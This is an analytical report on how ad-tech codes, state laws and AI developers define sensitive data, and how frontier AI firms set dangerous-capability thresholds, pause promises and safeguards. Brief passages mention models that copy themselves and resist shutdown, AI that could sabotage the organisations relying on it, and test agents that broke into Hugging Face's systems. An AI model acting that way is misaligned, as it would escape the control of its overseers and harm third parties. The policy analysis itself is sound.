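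The commentary on the Network Advertising Initiative's (NAI) 2020 code classified the termination of a pregnancy as sensitive, but not pregnancy itself or an interest in vitamins and supplements. *NAI's 2020 Code of Conduct Expands Self-Regulation for Ad Tech Providers*, by Harris, Gray and Richards, summarized the code for the Future of Privacy Forum, a think tank. Washington's attorney general treats the purchase of a non-prescription product as health data only when the company draws a conclusion about the buyer's health from it. A company can therefore use a record of a vitamin purchase to sell more vitamins without consent, but it needs consent to use that record to predict a pregnancy.

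The clinic is the clearest case, since only the IAB's list leaves it out. Texas and Washington both protect precise location, although Washington does so only where it could show that someone is seeking health care. Washington also restricts drawing a virtual boundary around a clinic to track or advertise to the people inside, even if they agree. Maryland and Oregon have gone further in limiting sales of precise location data. The NAI describes their limits as categorical, and some companies have withdrawn location services in those states.

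Blurring a location is one way to avoid the consent rule. The NAI saw companies cut coordinates to two decimal places, which leaves a square about a kilometre across. Texas defines precise location as accurate to within 1,750 feet (about 530 metres), so a company that receives only the blurred coordinates may not need consent. That square might still contain only one place anyone would visit, such as a clinic. Under its 2020 code, the NAI (2019) required consent if a member received raw location data, even if the member blurred it afterwards.

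No version of the NAI's rules has required consent for data on political leaning. In 2020 members had to publish the names of political audience categories such as "Republican", but Harris and colleagues noted that a company could avoid this by targeting "gun owners" or "vegetarians". An older comparison in the National Law Review lists political opinion as sensitive under only one of five privacy laws. The European Union's data protection law protects it.

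The Framework gives the Washington resident more protection for the vitamins than the 2020 code did, but that protection comes from a statute the company would have to obey anyway. Where no statute applies, the Framework adds very little. Washington had no general privacy law when the Framework took effect, and members must offer a choice only "for those activities which require choice under applicable laws". So for the political record, a member may not even have to give a Washington resident a way to object, though every earlier NAI code required one. In practice, many members let all Americans opt out, and the NAI's website still directs people to another industry group's opt-out tools.

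### Why inferences are the hardest case

A list works well for recorded facts, such as an account number or a diagnosis, but companies can also infer sensitive information from facts that are not on any list. The legal scholar Daniel Solove, whom the NAI cites, notes that purchases of lotion, soap and cotton balls can reveal something about a person's health when a company analyses them together. He also recounts how the retailer Target used purchase data to give its customers a "pregnancy prediction score". The individual purchases are not sensitive, so the sensitivity comes from how the company uses the data, which outsiders can rarely see.

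An inference can also be wrong, as when a company places a healthy person in an audience labelled "Heart Disease". According to the NAI, the Texas wording probably does not cover this, because a false guess reveals no fact about the person. The NAI thinks the label could count as sensitive information under Connecticut's law, because the company used the data to associate the person with an illness. The Connecticut approach seems better. Under a test that depends on accuracy, a company with a poor predictive model has fewer duties than a company with a good one, and a company can reduce its duties by not checking whether its guesses are right.

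It is also unclear how probable an inference has to be to count as sensitive. In one of the NAI's hypothetical cases, a company advertises a diabetes drug to people over 65 with incomes below $25,000. About 40% of that group have diabetes, compared with roughly 15% of all adults, so the advert is about 2.7 times as likely to reach somebody with the disease. The NAI concludes that the audience is not sensitive, because the company has not attributed diabetes to any individual. It accepts that the answer could change if diabetes were so common in the group that membership amounted to a diagnosis, but does not say how common that would be.

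The NAI's 2020 guidance treated an audience as safe if it included at least 10% of the people a member could reach, used only demographic facts such as age, and had a label that described those facts. The test was crude because it set a minimum audience size but did not limit how many people in the audience were ill. But two members who applied it to the same audience would have got the same answer.

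Two companies could show the same diabetes advert to the same older, poorer people, with one labelling them "over 65, low income" and the other "likely diabetic". Only the second has clearly made a health inference, although the audience sees no difference. The distinction is defensible because a list of names marked "likely diabetic" could do more damage if it leaked. But it also rewards companies for leaving their reasoning out of their records.

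State laws are beginning to address inferences directly. The legal blog Byte Back (2024) notes that Colorado requires consent for sensitive conclusions drawn from ordinary data, while California's right to limit the use of sensitive data applies only if a company collects or processes the data to infer something about a person. Authorities also disagree about reading habits. In a 2024 case about health websites, a federal court in Texas called a visitor's intent "unknowable". A year later, California's attorney general settled with the publisher Healthline over sharing the titles of articles, including one for people "Newly Diagnosed with Ulcerative Colitis". But the NAI points out that the state relied on readers' reasonable expectations and did not allege that the titles were sensitive information under its privacy statute.

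The NAI had answered this question for its members before the Framework. *Demographic Health Advertising Best Practices* (2023) restated the NAI's long-held view that browsing could support a sensitive inference about certain medical conditions. The question is getting harder because software increasingly chooses the audience. Ficarrotta, speaking for the NAI in IAPP's *NAI issues dos and don'ts guidance for AI agentic workflows in adtech*, said that generative tools can "build audiences nobody specified the members of in advance". A company may then have no label to examine and no employee who remembers making the inference.

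### Codes that name the data instead

Some industries list the specific types of data that need extra protection instead of relying on the word "sensitive". In 2014 two associations of carmakers published privacy principles for connected vehicles that single out location, biometric data, and driver behaviour such as speed and braking habits. A carmaker needs consent before it uses this data for marketing or passes it to outside companies for those companies' own use. The associations later merged into the Alliance for Automotive Innovation, which has kept the principles. The list suits the cars of 2014. It defines biometric data as physical characteristics that identify a person, so heart-rate readings from a sensor in the driver's seat would probably fall outside it.

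The Future of Privacy Forum took a similar approach in its 2018 best practices for consumer genetic testing, which it developed with companies including 23andMe and Ancestry. The practices protect all genetic data as a class, so no company has to decide whether a gene linked to baldness is less sensitive than one linked to cancer. They also require a company to get separate express consent before passing a customer's data to others. Several states have since passed similar genetic privacy laws.

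The NAI also has a list of sensitive places, but it applies only to companies that volunteer for it. The NAI's *Guidance, Standards & Best Practices* page includes enhanced standards for providers of precise location data, updated in October 2024. Companies that adopt them agree not to use or sell location data linked to places such as houses of worship, addiction treatment centres and shelters for victims of domestic abuse. The NAI wrote that list for the whole country while state laws differed, which weakens the case against a shared definition of health data.

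Lists like these go out of date, as the car example suggests, and a company can design a product to fall outside them. They work best when an industry collects a few well-understood kinds of data. Advertising companies collect almost anything, so the NAI's problem is harder than the carmakers'.

### What AI developers count as sensitive

AI developers face the same question about the text they gather for training and what people type into their chatbots. They mostly answer it in their own privacy policies and announcements, so each company decides for itself. Google's privacy policy describes sensitive personal information by example: confidential medical facts, racial or ethnic origins, political or religious beliefs, and sexuality. Meta announced in October 2025 that it would use people's conversations with its AI to choose adverts, but not conversations about religion, sexual orientation,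 politics, health, race or ethnicity, philosophical beliefs or trade union membership. The political leaning in the example above would be sensitive under both definitions, though it was not under any of the NAI's.

Other developers have been less specific. When OpenAI added memory to ChatGPT in 2024, it said it was steering the system away from remembering sensitive information, such as health details, unless a user asked. In January 2026 it planned to keep adverts away from "sensitive or regulated topics" and gave health, mental health and politics as examples. Anthropic told users in August 2025 that it would filter or obscure "sensitive data" when it trained on their chats, but the announcement did not define the phrase.

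These policies cover advertising and memory in much more detail than training. OpenAI's 2023 report on GPT-4 described removing personal information from the training data "where feasible". Jennifer King and colleagues at Stanford, in *User Privacy and Large Language Models* (2025), read the privacy policies of six American developers. They found that all six appeared to train on users' chats by default, and that this material could include health and biometric information that people had disclosed. Somebody who tells a chatbot about their diabetes may therefore never be shown insulin adverts because of it, while the conversation is still used to train a model.

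Filtering works well for some sensitive information. Software can find and delete Social Security numbers because they have a fixed format. A message about months off work and weekly trips to a particular hospital ward has no such pattern, but a reader could easily guess the writer's illness. Language models can make such guesses too. In *Beyond Memorization* (2023), Robin Staab and colleagues gave several models real Reddit posts and asked for facts such as the writer's location, income and sex. The best model's first guess was right up to 85% of the time, and models have improved a great deal since. A developer could therefore remove every item on its list of sensitive data and still leave enough text for a model to infer many of them.

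## Who decides what counts as a dangerous capability

AI developers decide for themselves which of their models' abilities are dangerous, and an international agreement, the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, asks them to. The British and South Korean governments announced the agreement at the 2024 Seoul summit. Its sixteen signatories included OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and xAI.

The central promise in AGORA's archived text of the *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024) is strict. Each company agreed to publish a safety framework with "thresholds at which severe risks" from a model "would be deemed intolerable" unless the company adequately reduced them. It also promised "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all" if it could not keep the risks below those thresholds.

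The phrase "would be deemed" in the promise does not specify who decides, but the rest of the text leaves the decision to the company. Governments and other "trusted actors" give input on the thresholds "as appropriate", and companies may continue with a model if "they assess" that the remaining risk would stay below the thresholds. A company that sets its thresholds very high can therefore keep the promise without ever having to stop.

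The text includes some protection against this. Companies must explain how they chose their thresholds and give specific examples of intolerable situations, and "it should be possible to assess whether thresholds have been breached". Companies may change their approach as the science develops, as long as they publish the changes and their reasons.

### From a threshold to a safeguard

To carry out the Seoul promise through a safety framework, a company chooses a risk area, writes a capability threshold for it, picks tests that stand in for the threshold, sets the score that counts as reaching it, decides who judges the results, and applies safeguards. The second version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (15 April 2025) leaves the company discretion at every step.

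OpenAI tracks three risk areas: biological and chemical weapons, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement, meaning models that speed up AI research. An area qualifies only if it could lead to severe harm, which OpenAI defines as thousands of people dead or gravely injured, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. The danger must also be plausible, measurable, impossible with the tools of 2021, and either immediate or irreversible. Requiring that a danger be measurable is convenient for testers, but it excludes dangers that nobody has learned to measure. OpenAI puts models that copy themselves and resist shutdown in a separate research category with no capability threshold.

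Companies can choose different capabilities to treat as dangerous. The version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* that took effect on 8 July 2026 has thresholds for biological and chemical weapons, for automated research, and for AI systems that could sabotage the organisations relying on them, but none for cyberattacks. A model that was exceptionally good at hacking but had no other dangerous skill would cross a threshold at OpenAI but not in Anthropic's policy, although Anthropic has other policies on how people may use its models.

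Companies also decide how to word the threshold. A model reaches OpenAI's "High" level in biology if it gives novices "meaningful counterfactual assistance" that enables them to create known biological or chemical threats. "Counterfactual" means compared with what novices could have done using the tools available in 2021. OpenAI defines a novice as anyone with a basic relevant technical background, but it does not define "meaningful".

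No company can test this directly, because that would mean helping novices to make weapons. Testers use substitutes, such as questions about laboratory problems or a harmless procedure that requires similar skills. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, published in May 2026 to show how the company meets Californian and European rules, describes automated tests of such "proxies" before each release. OpenAI uses them mainly to rule out danger. A low score on some of them can show that a model is below a threshold, but a high score does not prove that the model has crossed it.

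OpenAI sets threshold scores before it runs the tests, but its published descriptions of the risk levels do not include those thresholds. Its finding also reflects "a holistic judgment based on the totality of available evidence", including how far OpenAI trusts the tests, so an outsider who knew every score might still be unable to predict the result.

At OpenAI and Anthropic, company employees decide what counts as a dangerous capability. At OpenAI, a Safety Advisory Group of senior staff recommends what to do, the chief executive or a designee approves or rejects the recommendation, and a board committee oversees the decision. At Anthropic, the chief executive and a Responsible Scaling Officer make the "ultimate determination". The officer also makes "judgment calls on policy interpretation", so Anthropic's policy has a designated interpreter, which the White House Accord lacks, but that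 person is an Anthropic employee.

A company can also change who does the testing without changing its framework. *OpenAI preparedness team* (Constantin, 2026) covered a Financial Times report that OpenAI had disbanded its preparedness team in July 2026. OpenAI disputes the report and says the team remains.

Once a model crosses a threshold, OpenAI promises safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" the risk. As one critic pointed out in *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, the framework's sections on safeguards set no level of assurance. A company could take "sufficiently" to allow one successful misuse in a thousand attempts or one in ten.

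### Five frameworks compared

The table below paraphrases the thresholds of five Seoul signatories. It uses the versions OpenAI published in April 2025, Google DeepMind in September 2025 and Anthropic in July 2026, along with Meta's *Frontier AI Framework* of February 2025 and xAI's *Risk Management Framework* of August 2025. Google DeepMind revised parts of its framework in April 2026, and Meta and xAI may also have changed their wording since.

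| Company | Biological weapons | Cyberattack | Automated AI research |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | High: gives novices "meaningful" help to create known threats. Critical: helps an expert develop a highly dangerous new one, or completes the whole process without people | High: automates attacks on reasonably well-defended targets, or the discovery and use of valuable flaws. Critical: does this for unknown flaws in many well-defended critical systems, or plans and carries out new kinds of attack | High: equals a capable mid-career assistant for every researcher. Critical: a superhuman research agent, or a generation of progress in a fifth of the time it took in 2024 |
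| Anthropic | "Significantly" helps people with basic technical backgrounds to make and use weapons. Separately, replaces scarce specialists in designing new ones | No threshold | Replaces all research staff at competitive cost, or doubles the pace of AI progress |
| Google DeepMind | Helps people with low to medium resources enough to add expected harm at severe scale | Helps with high-impact attacks enough to add expected harm at severe scale | Substantially speeds up AI progress, or could replace any Google team that works on improving AI |
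| Meta | Lets less skilled people spread known weapons, or skilled people make high-impact ones | Breaks into a well-protected company network unaided, or finds and uses critical unknown flaws before defenders can fix them | No threshold |
| xAI | Limits how often the model answers restricted requests to fewer than 1 in 20 | No separate threshold | No threshold |

In its thresholds for weapons, OpenAI compares a model with the tools available in 2021. For new kinds of weapon, Anthropic suggests comparing it with a world that has only the best AI models of 2023. A fixed date is valuable because models improve in small steps. A company that compared each model with its predecessor could find every step harmless, even if the steps together turned a useless assistant into an expert one.

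Under Meta's framework, a model reaches the highest risk level only if it would "uniquely" enable a catastrophic scenario. Once a rival has released a model that enables the same scenario, Meta's next model may fall below that level without being any safer.

The companies also differ in who makes the decision, what they may do after a rival's release, and when they promise to stop. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, by the AI-testing research group METR, identifies conditions for halting development in eight company policies, including those of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta, but not in xAI's. The paper appears to predate the 2026 revisions.

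| Company | Who decides | Effect of a rival's release | Promise to stop |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Chief executive or designate; the board may reverse the decision | May adjust safeguards, on conditions | Halt development at Critical until it has specified adequate safeguards |
| Anthropic | Chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer | May weigh its own risk against the risk rivals already pose, with approval from its board and trust | Delay in two scenarios only |
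| Google DeepMind | Internal councils | Adoption of the protocols may depend on whether others adopt similar ones (February 2025 version) | On METR's list |
| Meta | Senior leaders | May lower a model's risk level, through the word "uniquely" | Stop development at the highest level |
| xAI | Staff the company designates | May weigh a model's benefits against its risks | Not on METR's list |

OpenAI introduced its clause about rivals in the April 2025 revision. Under the earlier rules, according to Fortune (2025), it would not release any model that presented more than a "medium" risk. Now, if it can confirm that another developer has released a system with High or Critical capability, it may adjust its own safeguards in that area. It must judge that doing so does not meaningfully increase the overall risk, announce the change publicly, keep its safeguards stronger than the rival's, and share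 information to support that claim. These conditions are fairly demanding, but OpenAI itself judges whether the change meaningfully increases the overall risk. Requiring stronger safeguards than the rival's also gives little protection if the rival has hardly any.

Google DeepMind was the third frontier developer to adopt a safety framework, in May 2024. The fourth version, from April 2026, added "tracked capability levels" in certain domains alongside the existing critical ones. *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, an outside analysis, found that these levels and a higher security standard improved the framework. But it called the new governance section thin and found that the framework still relied on internal judgment with little outside accountability.

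### What became of the promises to pause

Anthropic made the best-known promise to pause and has since withdrawn most of it. Its 2023 policy sorted protections into AI Safety Levels and, as PC Gamer quotes it, required the company "to temporarily pause training of more powerful models" if its models outgrew its safety procedures. Version 3.0, which took effect on 24 February 2026, dropped that commitment. In *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, Williams and Freund call this the policy's most significant revision so far.

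Anthropic's reason is a collective action problem, in which everyone would do better if all acted but no one gains by acting alone. If one careful developer pauses while others continue, the developers with the weakest protections set the pace, and the careful one can no longer do safety research on the best models. Anthropic therefore split its policy into two parts. One describes what it plans to do whatever its rivals do. The other makes recommendations for the whole industry, and Anthropic wrote that it "cannot commit to following them unilaterally".

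In the current version, Anthropic promises to delay in two situations. In the first, it has or will soon have a "highly capable" model and has clear evidence that no competitor is close behind. In the second, it has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can make a strong case that it has contained the catastrophic risks. "Highly capable" means that a model has crossed the threshold for automated AI research, so one that could help make a biological weapon triggers neither promise unless it also crosses that threshold. Neither promise covers the most likely situation, a close race in which at least one competitor is careless. Since version 3.1 of 2 April, the policy has stated that Anthropic may pause in other cases and would "strongly consider" it.

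The argument about rivals has some force, but every developer can use it. If five companies each wait until the other four are safe, none of them has to stop. Anthropic conceded that the situation it feared "has not yet arisen", so it gave up the commitment before a race had tested it. One critic, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, welcomed the company's honesty but wrote that it was "basically giving up on hard commitments".

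At the same time, Anthropic committed to publishing a Risk Report every three to six months that explains whether it thinks the benefits of its models justify their risks. If it relies heavily on the argument that rivals already pose the same dangers, its board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate body that helps oversee the company, must approve. On 29 April, version 3.2 gave the trust the power to request an outside review of a report. These duties make Anthropic's reasoning easier to examine but do not oblige it to stop.

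The change is also hard to reconcile with Anthropic's promise in Seoul not to develop or deploy a model whose risks it could not keep below its thresholds. That promise did not depend on what its competitors did. Anthropic could reply that the Seoul text lets companies change their approach if they publish their reasons, as Anthropic did. It is unclear whether this permission covers dropping the central promise, and nobody has the authority to decide.

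OpenAI still promises in writing to "halt further development" when a model reaches a Critical threshold, until it has specified safeguards that would meet a Critical standard. On 7 August 2026 it determined that Astra, an unreleased model, might have Critical capabilities in cybersecurity. Shortly before, agents taking one of OpenAI's hacking tests had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models.

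OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), published on 18 August, reports that the company paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on the latest models it meant to release. This stage of training rewards a model for good results. OpenAI also held back its largest planned training run, while some Astra training continued under stricter security. According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), it restarted the large run on 28 August. On 1 September it announced that Astra met the Critical threshold and that its safeguards were good enough for release. It released the model two days later.

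If every kind of training counts as "development", OpenAI did not halt. But the clause applies only until OpenAI has specified adequate safeguards, and OpenAI decides what is adequate, so it could end the halt by finishing its own standard. OpenAI still reported "great cost and delays to frontier research", but it linked the pause to the Hugging Face break-in as well as to Astra, so it is hard to tell how much the clause itself contributed.

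OpenAI also used its discretion cautiously in classifying Astra. The threshold refers to "many hardened real-world critical systems". In the expert-led tests that OpenAI described, Astra found previously unknown flaws in a browser and an operating system and turned them into working attacks. A company that wanted to avoid the Critical label could have argued that two systems are not "many".

The safeguards are harder to judge because the framework does not state what refusal rate would have been too low. In OpenAI's tests of attempts to trick the model into harmful hacking, Astra refused 91.5% of requests, compared with 59% for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. Monitoring and limits on access add further protection.

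The August announcement also promised to "evolve" the Preparedness Framework. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) called this a rewrite, prompted by models approaching thresholds that were mostly hypothetical in 2023. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, dated 28 September, reported that the company was still working on a framework for its new practices. OpenAI appears not to have published the rewrite by early December. It paused work on its most powerful models again in September, according to RBC-Ukraine's *OpenAI готова відмовитися від надрозуму, якщо людство не зможе його контролювати*. OpenAI has therefore shown that it will pause work temporarily, but it is revising the rules that would require it to do so.

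### A worked example: from 20% to 45%

Suppose a company gives 200 people with a basic background in biology a harmless laboratory task that resembles one step in making a pathogen. Half use ordinary internet search, and 20% of them succeed. The other half also use the company's new model, and 45% succeed.

With the model, the success rate rises from 20% to 45%, a gain of 25 percentage points, or 2.25 times the original rate. With 100 people in each group, the 95% confidence interval for the gain runs from about 12 to 38 points, so the model almost certainly helps. With 20 people in each group and the same success rates, the interval would run from a slight loss to a gain of about 53 points. Anthropic's policy sets no minimum number of participants, so a company that preferred an inconclusive answer could run a small study.

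The figures also depend on how the company relates the task to building a weapon. If building one requires five independent steps, each as hard as the task, a novice's chance of completing all five rises from 0.2⁵, or about 0.03%, to 0.45⁵, or about 1.8%. The model makes success almost 58 times as likely, but a novice would still fail more than 98% of the time. A manager could fairly call this either a dramatic increase or a small risk.

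| Company | Does the result cross a threshold? | What would follow if it did | Where the text gives no answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Possibly High | Strong security, and safeguards against misuse before outside release | How large a gain is "meaningful"; whether one task can stand for making a weapon |
| Anthropic | Possibly the lower of its two biological thresholds | Protections at least as strong as its current ones, with no duty to delay | How much help is "significant"; which tests count |
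| Google DeepMind | Only if the gain adds expected harm at severe scale | A plan for security and safeguards | How many people would try; how much harm is "severe" |
| Meta | Possibly high, its second-highest level | No release until safeguards reduce the risk | How much help is "significant" |
| xAI | The study has no bearing on the limit | Release depends on how rarely the model answers restricted requests | What to do about a far more helpful model that still refuses often enough |

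OpenAI's baseline is the tools available in 2021, but participants who searched the internet in 2026 would also have seen answers written by AI. Some of the 20% may have succeeded because of that help, so the study would understate what the model adds. OpenAI would have to block those answers or estimate their effect, and the threshold does not specify which it should do.

Google DeepMind's wording requires a different calculation. If *N* people a year would try to make a weapon, the extra expected harm is roughly *N* × (*p*₁ − *p*₀) × *H*, where *p*₀ and *p*₁ are the chances of success without and with the model and *H* is the harm from one success. Using the five-step figures, ten attempts a year would produce about 0.18 additional successes, or one every five or six years. One attempt a year would produce one every 55 years. The laboratory study measures neither the number of attempts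 nor the harm, so the company has to estimate both.

OpenAI would probably treat this model as High, because a 25-point gain makes the danger hard to rule out, and in 2025 the company chose caution when its tests left that doubt. The result might change very little at Anthropic, which already plans to keep or improve the protections it applies for this threshold. These precautions make the words "meaningful" and "significant" less important at the biological thresholds that current models have reached. The words will matter again if a company wants to remove a safeguard because it thinks its model is less dangerous than it feared.

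### What OpenAI's framework strictly requires

The companies are more cautious in practice than their texts require. In *The 2025 OpenAI Preparedness Framework does not guarantee any AI risk mitigation*, Coggins, Saeri and colleagues (2025) tried to separate what OpenAI's framework requires from what it only describes. They used a theory of how objects shape behaviour. In this theory, an object can demand, request, encourage, allow, discourage or refuse an action. For example, a car that chimes when the driver's seat belt is undone requests that the driver fasten it, while a car that will not start until the belt is fastened demands it.

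Coggins and colleagues compared OpenAI's 2025 Preparedness Framework with 24 categories of AI risk from a repository at MIT. They concluded that the framework requests some evaluation in three categories, demands it in none, and only allows it in most of the others, including fraud and disinformation. They also concluded that it encourages OpenAI to release models with "Medium" capabilities for severe harm, because the 2025 version dropped that label and set no safeguards for models at that level.

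Under the framework, the chief executive appoints the members of the Safety Advisory Group, controls the resources for testing, and may reject the group's recommendations. The chief executive may also decide without the group, which, in the framework's words, "does not have the ability to 'filibuster'". The board can reverse a decision "where necessary", but it does not have to review every one.

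The study's main conclusion, that OpenAI's framework guarantees no risk mitigation, is less informative than it sounds. Coggins and colleagues reason partly that the framework is "nothing more than a PDF file", but by that test no voluntary code could require anything, and OpenAI's instruction to halt development would count the same as a vague promise to take safety seriously. The list of risks is narrow partly because the framework deals with severe harm, and Coggins and colleagues acknowledge that OpenAI tests for bias, deception and other problems elsewhere. Dropping the word "Medium" also seems to allow releases at that level more than it encourages them.

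The study seems to be out of date on one point. Based on a May 2024 announcement, it reports that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, helps to lead the board committee that oversees his own decisions. That September, OpenAI reorganized the committee under Zico Kolter, a computer scientist at Carnegie Mellon University, without Altman as a member. Oversight is therefore more independent than the study suggests. But within the company, below the board, the framework still gives nobody the power to stop a release that the chief executive wants.

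### Why developers avoid fixed numbers

Developers defend their avoidance of fixed numbers by saying that the science of testing is immature, which also helps to excuse the open terms in the White House commitments. Anthropic's first policy did set numbers, requiring its testers to use 1% of a model's computing budget to draw out its abilities and to leave a sixfold safety buffer before a threshold. Anthropic removed both figures in October 2024, explaining that specific methods go out of date and that the science was "not currently mature enough" to predict the right buffer. It also rewrote its threshold for automated research in April and July 2026, and admits that the idea "has proven difficult to operationalize".

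OpenAI's experience with Astra supports the defence. The model scored 100% on ExploitBench, a public test of whether an AI can turn known software flaws into attacks. OpenAI worried that some of the answers might have leaked into the model's training, so it built a new test from 20 more recently disclosed flaws. If a framework had fixed a passing score on the original test years in advance, that threshold would have meant very little by then.

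But companies do use numbers when they find them useful. Anthropic defines automated research partly by whether models can replace its researchers at no more than five times the cost, and OpenAI by whether progress takes a fifth of the time it took in 2024. OpenAI also sets the threshold scores for its biology and cyberattack tests in advance, so immature science is not a reason to keep them private. Secrecy might help prevent cheating on the tests, but that reason is weaker after each release, when a company could publish its scores.

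When the evidence is uncertain, deciding what counts as dangerous depends more on how much risk somebody is willing to accept, and the company that profits from a release is poorly placed to make that choice for everyone else. Anthropic largely accepts this, warning that "one actor's view" of good risk assessment may differ greatly from another's. It recommends that third parties decide which developers must make a case for safety and whether the case is adequate.

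OpenAI made a similar proposal at the end of November 2026, calling for capability thresholds shared by all the leading developers. Each developer would have to prove that its safeguards were adequate before crossing the next threshold. RBC-Ukraine reports that OpenAI suggested measuring progress partly by perplexity, a score for how well a model predicts text, but warned that no measure of intelligence can guarantee control. For the first threshold, developers would have to show that they could monitor their models' behaviour well enough. "Well enough" would also need a definition, and if each developer wrote its own, the shared thresholds would have the same weakness as the ones they replaced.

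## What differing definitions do to protection across firms

Two companies can word a promise differently and still protect people equally well, so separate thresholds don't always do harm. OpenAI assumes they do when it calls for shared ones. The harm depends on how far apart the companies' standards are and on whether the people at risk can avoid the weakest one.

### Scoring twelve safety frameworks

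The most detailed comparison of AI companies' standards comes from SaferAI, a French non-profit organisation that rates how the companies manage risk. In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) scored the twelve companies that had published a framework after the Seoul summit. They adapted 65 criteria from industries such as aviation, nuclear power and finance, and sorted them into four equally weighted groups. One researcher scored three of the groups and another scored the fourth, governance, then two more checked the scores for consistency. The team published a quotation and a reason for each of the 780 scores.

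A company scored 0% on a criterion if its framework did not mention the subject, 50% if it covered the subject decently but with important gaps, and 100% if its coverage was exemplary. "We may consider" scored lower than "we will".

| Part of the framework | Median company | Best practice of all twelve combined |
|---|---|---|
| Identifying risks | 16% | 47% |
| Analysing risks and setting limits | 17% | 39% |
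| Safeguards | 21% | 54% |
| Governance | 20% | 75% |
| Overall | 18% | 54% |

Anthropic scored highest with 34%, just ahead of OpenAI with 33%, and Cohere scored lowest with 8%. These scores are low, but the scale is deliberately demanding because its criteria come from industries that have had decades to develop their methods. The right-hand column is a fairer test because it combines the highest scores that any company achieved on each criterion. A company that matched the best score on every criterion would get 54%, three times the median. Each of those promises has already been made in writing by at least one company, which makes it hard for the others to call them impossible.

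The gap is widest in governance. Banks have long had risk committees and internal auditors, yet seven of the twelve frameworks do not mention internal audit of AI risk. Stelling and colleagues suggest that companies could adopt known methods for governance, whereas methods for analysing risk may not exist yet.

The 54% is probably somewhat high. Scoring by judgement produces some lenient marks, and taking the highest of twelve marks on every criterion tends to select them. Some of the best practices may also have been easy to promise. On 16 of the 65 criteria, a company outside the five leading developers had the top score, and a company with less capable models may never have to do what it wrote.

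The scores measure documents, so they cannot show what companies do. A company can score badly despite careful staff if its framework is thin, or score well while ignoring a detailed one. xAI promised in its framework to share test results, then released its Grok 4 model without the usual report on them. The *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025) also cites a study that found companies had kept earlier voluntary commitments unevenly. The scores also don't measure whether a promised process is any good. A company can earn marks for defining a threshold even if the threshold is too high to catch anything.

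Some of the marks are open to dispute. Stelling and colleagues gave no company more than 10% for measurable limits on its safeguards against misuse, although xAI's framework sets a limit of answering one in twenty restricted requests. They may have counted that limit under another heading. They put Meta a point ahead of Google DeepMind, while a rival scorecard, AI Lab Watch, gave Google DeepMind 20% and Meta 5% because it considered more than the frameworks. Stelling and colleagues disclose that SaferAI helped write the framework of G42, an Emirati company that came third. Anthropic's 34% is for its May 2025 policy, which it has since replaced.

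### Commitments that weakened without explanation

Two companies revised their frameworks while Stelling and colleagues were scoring them, and both lost marks. In February 2025 xAI committed to having outside experts test its safeguards. By August it had dropped that commitment and wrote only that it "may" give such experts fuller versions of its publications. It had also promised to notify law enforcement immediately in an emergency, but now wrote that it "may" do so. The August version left out the specific capability thresholds set in an earlier draft. By then xAI had released Grok 4, whose results on hacking tests exceeded those thresholds.

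Google DeepMind made similar changes between the second and third versions of its framework. It merged two cyberattack thresholds, which had included numerical benchmarks, into one without any. The second version gave twice the 2020 to 2024 rate as an example of a dangerous acceleration of AI research, which the third replaced with "historical rates". The third version also replaced the names of three internal councils with "appropriate governance function".

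Stelling and colleagues are cautious about what this proves. A company may tighten its internal rules while simplifying the public ones, or it may have learned that a number was wrong. New evidence could justify dropping a benchmark, but it is harder to see what scientific finding would justify removing the names of the people in charge. The companies could have settled the question by publishing their reasons. Anthropic published its reasons in 2026 when it withdrew most of its promise to pause, so readers could at least dispute them.

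### How harm adds up across firms

A framework's score of 34% does not mean that it prevents 34% of the danger. Suppose five AI companies apply different standards and block 95%, 95%, 90%, 90% and 50% of attempts to get help with a cyberattack. This spread is plausible, given how much more often Astra refused such requests than its predecessor did.

The five companies' blocking rates average 84%. That is the overall rate if misusers are spread evenly across the companies and stay with the one they already use. A misuser who can choose will go to the fifth company, where the rate is only 50%. If misusers try every company once, and the results are independent, the chance that all five block them is 0.95 × 0.95 × 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.5, or about 37%, so they get through at least once about 63% of the time.

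This changes which improvements are worth making. If one of the best companies goes from blocking 95% of misuse to 99%, a misuser who can choose the weakest company is unaffected. If the weakest goes from 50% to 80%, that misuser's chance of success falls from 50% to 20%. The strict companies' safeguards still help against misusers who don't shop around. With the weakest company still at 50%, the overall blocking rate is about 77% if only a fifth of misusers seek it out.

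For personal data, the total risk across firms matters more than a single bad firm. Suppose ten firms hold data about the same person, and each has a 3% chance of exposing it in a given year. If the risks are independent, the chance of at least one exposure is 1 − 0.97¹⁰, or about 26%. If nine firms had a 1% risk and the tenth had 21%, the average would still be 3% and the chance of an exposure would be only slightly higher, at 28%. Bringing all ten firms down to 1% would cut that chance to under 10%.

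Independence is a strong assumption, because firms often use the same suppliers. If all ten firms kept the person's data with one supplier, and its failure were the only risk, the chance of any exposure would be 3%, but a failure would expose the data held for all ten at once.

Some harms fall only on a firm's own customers. If the same five percentages described how often each company's chatbot catches its own dangerous medical mistakes, the right measure would be the average weighted by each company's number of customers. If the companies had 40%, 30%, 20%, 8% and 2% of all customers, in the same order, the average customer would get about 93% protection. Customers could also move to a better company if they could tell which one it was.

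| Promise | How the harm adds up | What decides the protection |
|---|---|---|
| Refuse to help with weapons or cyberattacks | Misusers can choose the company | The weakest company whose model is capable enough |
| Protect a model's weights from thieves | Thieves can choose the target | The weakest company whose model is worth stealing |
| Keep control of its own models | A disaster at any company could harm everybody | The companies' risks added together |
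| Keep personal data safe | Many firms hold data on the same person | The firms' risks added together |
| Let customers appeal to a human | Each firm affects its own customers | The average, weighted by number of customers |

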